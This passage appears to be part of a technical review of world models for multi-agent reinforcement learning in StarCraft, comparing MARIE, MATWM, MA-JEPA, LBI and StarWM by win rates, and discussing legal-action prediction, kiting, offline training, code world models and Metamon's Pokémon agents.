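StarCraft tests whether a model can account for teammates' actions. Suppose an enemy has 10 health points left and each shot removes 6. One shot leaves it alive and two kill it, so a model that receives only one agent's action can't predict whether the enemy survives. A model that receives every agent's action has far more to learn, since five agents with 12 actions each can act in 248,832 combinations.

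*Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents MARIE, a world model that predicts each agent's observations separately. A second network summarises what the whole team sees and does, and gives each agent its own version of the summary. Without the summaries, MARIE did about as well in a battle with three units but clearly worse with larger teams. Zhang and colleagues also tried a single model of the whole team. It worked with two units but learned much more slowly with more than three, and it needed over twice the computing time.

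*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) describes a different approach, MATWM, in which each agent practises alone in the model while a network predicts what its teammates will do. This creates a milder form of the opponent problem, because teammates keep learning and old recordings show how they used to play. MATWM therefore trains its model mostly on recent games. Its performance still dipped at times, and Deihim and colleagues suspect this happened when the model had not yet adjusted to the agents' changing policies.

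The third agent, from *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), uses a model that predicts a compressed code for each agent's next observation instead of reconstructing the observation. The model makes this prediction from the states and actions of the whole team. The agent then updates its internal state from the code as it would from a real observation, so the policy receives the same kind of input in the model as in the game, without information that a single unit wouldn't have.

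All three agents keep playing real battles while they learn. The table shows win rates in five battles. DMAWM is another agent that trains in a world model, while MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, has no world model. The figures for MARIE are medians from a separate experiment with the same amounts of real play, so small differences from the other columns mean little. In "MMM", both sides have the same mixed army with a healing aircraft, and in "corridor", six Zealots face 24 Zerglings.

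| Battle | Real steps | MAPPO | MARIE | DMAWM | MA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 100,000 | 66% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| MMM | 100,000 | 21% | 25% | 90% | 91% |
| 3s vs 4z | 100,000 | 0% | 64% | 96% | 74% |
| 2c vs 64zg | 200,000 | 0% | 24% | 75% | 78% |
| corridor | 400,000 | 0% | 47% | 50% | 66% |

In the last three battles, MAPPO didn't win a single test game, so practice in a world model helps when real play is limited. MATWM has only been tested with smaller budgets of 50,000 steps in the easier battles and 200,000 in the harder ones. It won 61% of games on average across 12 battles, compared with 57% for MARIE and 24% for the best method without a world model. With four training runs per battle and large differences between runs, MATWM's lead over MARIE could easily be due to chance.

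### Predicting which actions are legal

In SMAC, the game provides a list of the actions each unit may take. For example, a unit can attack only enemies within range, and a dead unit can do nothing. The world model generates rollouts without the game, so a network has to predict which actions are legal. Deihim and colleagues point out that one illegal action can produce an impossible state and spoil the rest of the rollout.

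The risk that the model will allow an illegal action grows with the number of actions. In 2c vs 64zg, each Colossus chooses among up to 70 actions, most of them attacks on particular Zerglings. Suppose 60 of the targets are out of range and the network gives each a 1% chance of being a legal target. If the program then draws each action's legality at random, as MA-JEPA does, a Colossus will have at least one illegal attack available in 45% of steps. If such attacks increase the agent's predicted reward, it will learn to shoot across the map. The recordings can't correct the model's predictions of what follows these attacks, because the real game never allows them.

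MA-JEPA has several safeguards against such mistakes. Its loss averages the errors on legal and illegal actions separately, so the network can't achieve a low loss by predicting that nearly every action is illegal. A unit that has died in a rollout stays dead, and if the network predicts no legal action for a unit, the unit does nothing. With 200,000 real steps, MA-JEPA won 78% of these battles, MARIE 24% and MATWM 7%. Zhang and colleagues identify legality as a particular difficulty in this battle, but none of the three papers measures how much of the gap is due to it.

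MuZero, by contrast, removes illegal moves only for the real position at the start of its search. Deeper in the search it allows any move. This works because illegal moves never occur in its training games, so the network learns to give them almost no probability. An agent that trains in the model for millions of steps has many more opportunities than a search does to find the exceptions.

### Hit-and-retreat tactics

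Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots have to come close to strike. Three Stalkers can therefore beat four Zealots by shooting, stepping back and shooting again, a tactic called kiting. MA-JEPA won 74% of these battles and DMAWM won 96%. Some of MA-JEPA's training runs produced nearly perfect play, while others did badly. Kaplowitz and colleagues report a similar weakness in the battle against five Zealots.

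Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that the rollouts are too short. Each MA-JEPA rollout covers only five steps, a little under two seconds of play, while kiting repeats the same sequence throughout the battle. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DMAWM's rollouts in the same comparison were only four steps long. In principle, the critic can pass the value of a won battle back through many short rollouts, as in Dreamer 3. Kaplowitz and colleagues also suggest that the model's compressed states may not reliably capture the sequence of moves, which fits the large differences between runs.

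MARIE's results suggest that the quality of the predictions matters. In the 3s vs 5z battle, MARIE won 89% of games, while MAMBA, an older agent with a recurrent world model, won 11%. When Zhang and colleagues compared both models' rollouts with the same recorded games of this battle, MARIE's errors grew much more slowly. But MARIE's win rate varied by almost 39 points between runs, so a more accurate model didn't make learning reliable.

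### Learning before Interaction

In *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained SMAC agents without any new play. They first used two exploration algorithms to record 50,000 games in each of ten battles. A program turned every recorded state into a picture and wrote a short description of each game, including the armies and the enemy's remaining health at the end. Their method, Learning before Interaction (LBI), has three parts.

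The first is a transformer that predicts the next picture, the game state, each agent's observation and the actions the recorded players would take. It predicts the change in the state instead of the new state. Without this, the prediction error rose from 0.016 to 0.434 and the agents' average return fell from 18.9 to 14.3. Removing the pictures only lowered the return to 18.6.

A second transformer supplies the rewards. It reads a whole game and assigns a reward to every agent's action. Its training alternates with that of a practice policy, and its main loss is

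L = −(average predicted return of recorded games) + (average predicted return of the practice policy's games).

The network therefore learns to reward actions that the recorded players took and the practice policy didn't. An additional penalty keeps the rewards for all possible actions small, so that an unfamiliar action can't get a huge reward by mistake. The descriptions also let the network learn from lost games. For example, a game that left the enemy with 50 health points is a valid demonstration of how to reach that result.

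Finally, new policies start from scratch and practise in the model. At each step, an agent's objective is

r − α · ln[π(a | o) / q(a | past)],

where r is the predicted reward, π is the agent's policy and q is the probability that a recorded player would have taken the same action. As in Dreamer 4, this discourages the agent from doing things the recorded players hardly ever did. When a unit's predicted health falls below zero, the program blanks out its later actions and observations, because the model might otherwise let dead soldiers walk around.

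The table gives win rates in the real game for nine of the ten recorded battles. MADT also imitates the recordings, but uses a transformer that takes the history of the game as input. In "MMM2", the enemy's mixed army is slightly larger than the agents'.

| Battle | Behavioural cloning | MADT | LBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 16% | 61% | 95% |
| 10m vs 11m | 26% | 83% | 90% |
| 2c vs 64zg | 17% | 62% | 71% |
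| 3s vs 5z | 0% | 81% | 93% |
| 5m vs 6m | 14% | 80% | 88% |
| 6h vs 8z | 9% | 31% | 67% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 0% | 27% | 83% |
| corridor | 0% | 70% | 87% |
| MMM2 | 0% | 54% | 96% |

LBI won 86% of games on average, MADT 61% and the clone 9%. MAPT and MA-TREX, which infer rewards from the recordings but have no world model, averaged 52% and 40%.

The clone won only 0 to 26% of its games, which is suspiciously low. The recorded games had an average return of 19.6 out of a maximum of about 20, so the recorded players must have won most of them, and a clone of such strong players should win more often. MADT is a fairer baseline, and LBI beat it in all nine battles.

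Liu and colleagues also compared LBI with five offline reinforcement-learning methods that learned from the game's own rewards. OMIGA was the best of the five in all four battles tested. The table shows average returns alongside those of the recorded games.

| Battle | Recorded games | OMIGA | LBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m vs 6m | 19.8 | 10.4 | 19.0 |
| 2c vs 64zg | 20.0 | 19.3 | 20.5 |
| 6h vs 8z | 18.8 | 12.7 | 19.0 |
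| corridor | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

Policies that had never played the real game therefore did about as well as the recorded players. That is a strong result for training on generated states, though it doesn't show that LBI can find better play than it was given. Beating OMIGA in 5m vs 6m is weak evidence for LBI, because OMIGA earned barely half the recorded return there and copying the recorded players would have been enough to beat it.

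It is also unclear how much of LBI's success came from the generated states rather than from the learned rewards. In a test on eight battles, half of them missing from the recordings, Liu and colleagues replaced the learned rewards with the game's own. The return fell from 19.5 to 16.7 in the recorded battles and from 18.5 to 14.1 in the new ones. SMAC mainly rewards damage to the enemy, so a wounded Marine earns nothing directly for stepping out of the line of fire. The learned reward was highest for that move. An offline method that used the learned rewards without rollouts would show what the world model added, but the paper doesn't include one.

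Removing both safeguards, the penalty on unfamiliar rewards and the term that keeps agents close to the recorded players, lowered the return to 12.4 in recorded battles and 9.8 in new ones. Removing only one lowered it much less. In new battles, the reward penalty mattered more.

Liu and colleagues also tested LBI in ten battles that weren't in the recordings.

| New battle | MADT | LBI |
|---|---|---|
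| 1c3s | 16% | 56% |
| 6m | 49% | 98% |
| 1c vs 32zg | 2% | 58% |
| 3s2z vs 2s3z | 0% | 18% |
| 1c3s6z | 16% | 65% |
| 1c2s7z | 6% | 28% |
| 6m vs 7m | 73% | 81% |
| 3s4z | 90% | 88% |
| 3s5z vs 3s7z | 10% | 22% |
| 9m vs 11m | 76% | 75% |

LBI did better than MADT in eight of the ten new battles, averaging 59% compared with MADT's 34%. All ten battles combine familiar units in different numbers, and Liu and colleagues expect the model to do poorly with unit types it has never seen. The enemy was the same built-in AI throughout.

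### Predicting the full game

The full game of StarCraft II adds an economy, construction and an opponent who is mostly out of sight. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents StarWM, a language model with 8 billion parameters. StarWM uses a player's current view and planned actions to predict, as text, what the player will see five seconds later.

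A scripted program played against the built-in AI to produce about 50,000 training examples. All of them come from one map, with both sides playing Terran. The table compares StarWM's predictions with a baseline that copies the present view as its prediction. Lower is better in every row except the second.

| What is predicted | Copying the present view | StarWM |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals, relative error | 0.49 | 0.19 |
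| Tasks in progress, F1 score (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Progress of those tasks, error in percentage points | 24.8 | 0.4 |
| Health of visible enemies, error in percentage points | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Positions of own units and buildings | 8.37 | 3.46 |
| Positions of visible enemies | 16.13 | 18.09 |

To compute the position score, a program pairs predicted units with real ones in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. Each pair adds the distance between its two units, and each unpaired unit adds a fixed amount. The score is the total divided by the combined number of predicted and real units. Suppose the model predicts two Marines, but the enemy has one tank and one Marine, which is 4 squares from the nearest predicted Marine. If each unpaired unit adds 20, the score is (4 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 11.

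StarWM predicts the consequences of the player's own decisions very well. For example, a building takes a fixed time to construct, so its progress five seconds later is predictable. StarWM's predictions of enemy positions are less accurate than simply copying the current ones. A single view doesn't show whether an enemy squad is about to attack, retreat or disappear into the fog, and a confident wrong guess produces a larger error than assuming that nothing moves. Giving the model two earlier views as well helped only slightly.

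An agent trained on such predictions could learn to manage an economy but learn very little about defending it. Simulating a ten-minute game would also take 120 five-second predictions, each built on the one before. Nobody seems to have trained an agent this way with StarWM, so it is unknown how badly the errors would build up.

Zhang and colleagues used StarWM during play instead. A separate language model with no special training in StarCraft proposed an action. StarWM predicted the result, and the language model kept or changed its proposal. In one example, the agent planned to build a supply depot, which allows a larger army. StarWM predicted that this would use up most of the minerals while 18 places in the army were still free, so the agent trained a worker instead.

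With a 32-billion-parameter language model making the decisions, these predictions raised the win rate against three levels of the built-in AI:

| Built-in AI | Without StarWM | With StarWM |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 50% |
| Harder | 25% | 40% |
| Very hard | 20% | 50% |

Each figure comes from only 20 games, so none of the three gains is certain on its own. The combined difference, 28 wins in 60 games compared with 13 in 60, is unlikely to be luck. With a smaller, 8-billion-parameter language model, the gains were 10, 5 and 20 points.

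Some of the improvement came from letting the agent revise its first choice of action. At the highest level, the smaller agent won none of its 20 games when it acted on its first choice, one when it could revise that choice without a prediction, two when an untrained language model made the predictions, and four when StarWM made them. A lack of supply depots held up the army 59% of the time when the agent could not revise its choice, 9% when it could revise without a prediction, and 6% with StarWM. StarWM probably helped, but the difference between one win and four is too small to say how much.

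The game also had to be paused while the agent made each decision. The smaller agent took 11.6 seconds on average to decide with StarWM, so without pauses, the moment that StarWM predicted would have passed before the agent acted. Training a policy on generated states would avoid this delay, because the finished policy no longer needs the model.

### Human replays, rules as code and real simulators

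AlphaStar Unplugged, a benchmark that DeepMind published in 2023, is the largest offline experiment with the full game, and it uses no generated states for training. Its data is a fixed collection of games between human players. The best agents trained on it won 90% of their games against an earlier AlphaStar agent that had been trained to imitate human play. The methods included behavioural cloning, offline reinforcement learning and a version of MuZero, but none of them trained a policy on long rollouts from a world model. Because these agents learned from recordings alone, their results are a good baseline for any future agent that trains on generated StarCraft games.

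For games with exact rules, a program may be a better model than a neural network. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model reads a description of a game and some recorded play, then writes the rules as Python code. The code lists the legal moves, computes the next state and determines who has won. A search algorithm uses the code to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this approach matched or beat a language model that chose its moves directly. Five of the ten games had hidden information.

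Code that simulates a game applies the same rules throughout, so if it subtracts the right price once, it will still do so after a thousand moves. A developer can also run it on recorded games to check that it reproduces them. But code repeats its mistakes just as consistently, and this check can miss them. If the code omits a rule against passing twice in a row, and no recorded player ever tried it, the code would still reproduce every recording, and an agent could build its whole strategy on passing. Writing the code is also much harder for a game like StarCraft, and even perfect rules don't predict what the opponent will do.

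Metamon, a 2025 project on competitive Pokémon battles, generated some of its training data under rules that were certain to be right. Its agents first learned offline from recordings of human battles. The developers then had agents play many additional battles against each other and added these to the training data. The best agents ranked among the top 10% of active human players online.

Those additional battles were synthetic in that no human played them, but the real battle simulator computed every result. An agent could not benefit from errors such as an attack that did too much damage or an opponent's Pokémon that vanished, because the simulator made none. Agents that practise against each other may still be unprepared for a person who plays differently. Metamon's success is evidence that offline training can make good use of artificial games, but it doesn't show whether a learned model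 could have generated them.
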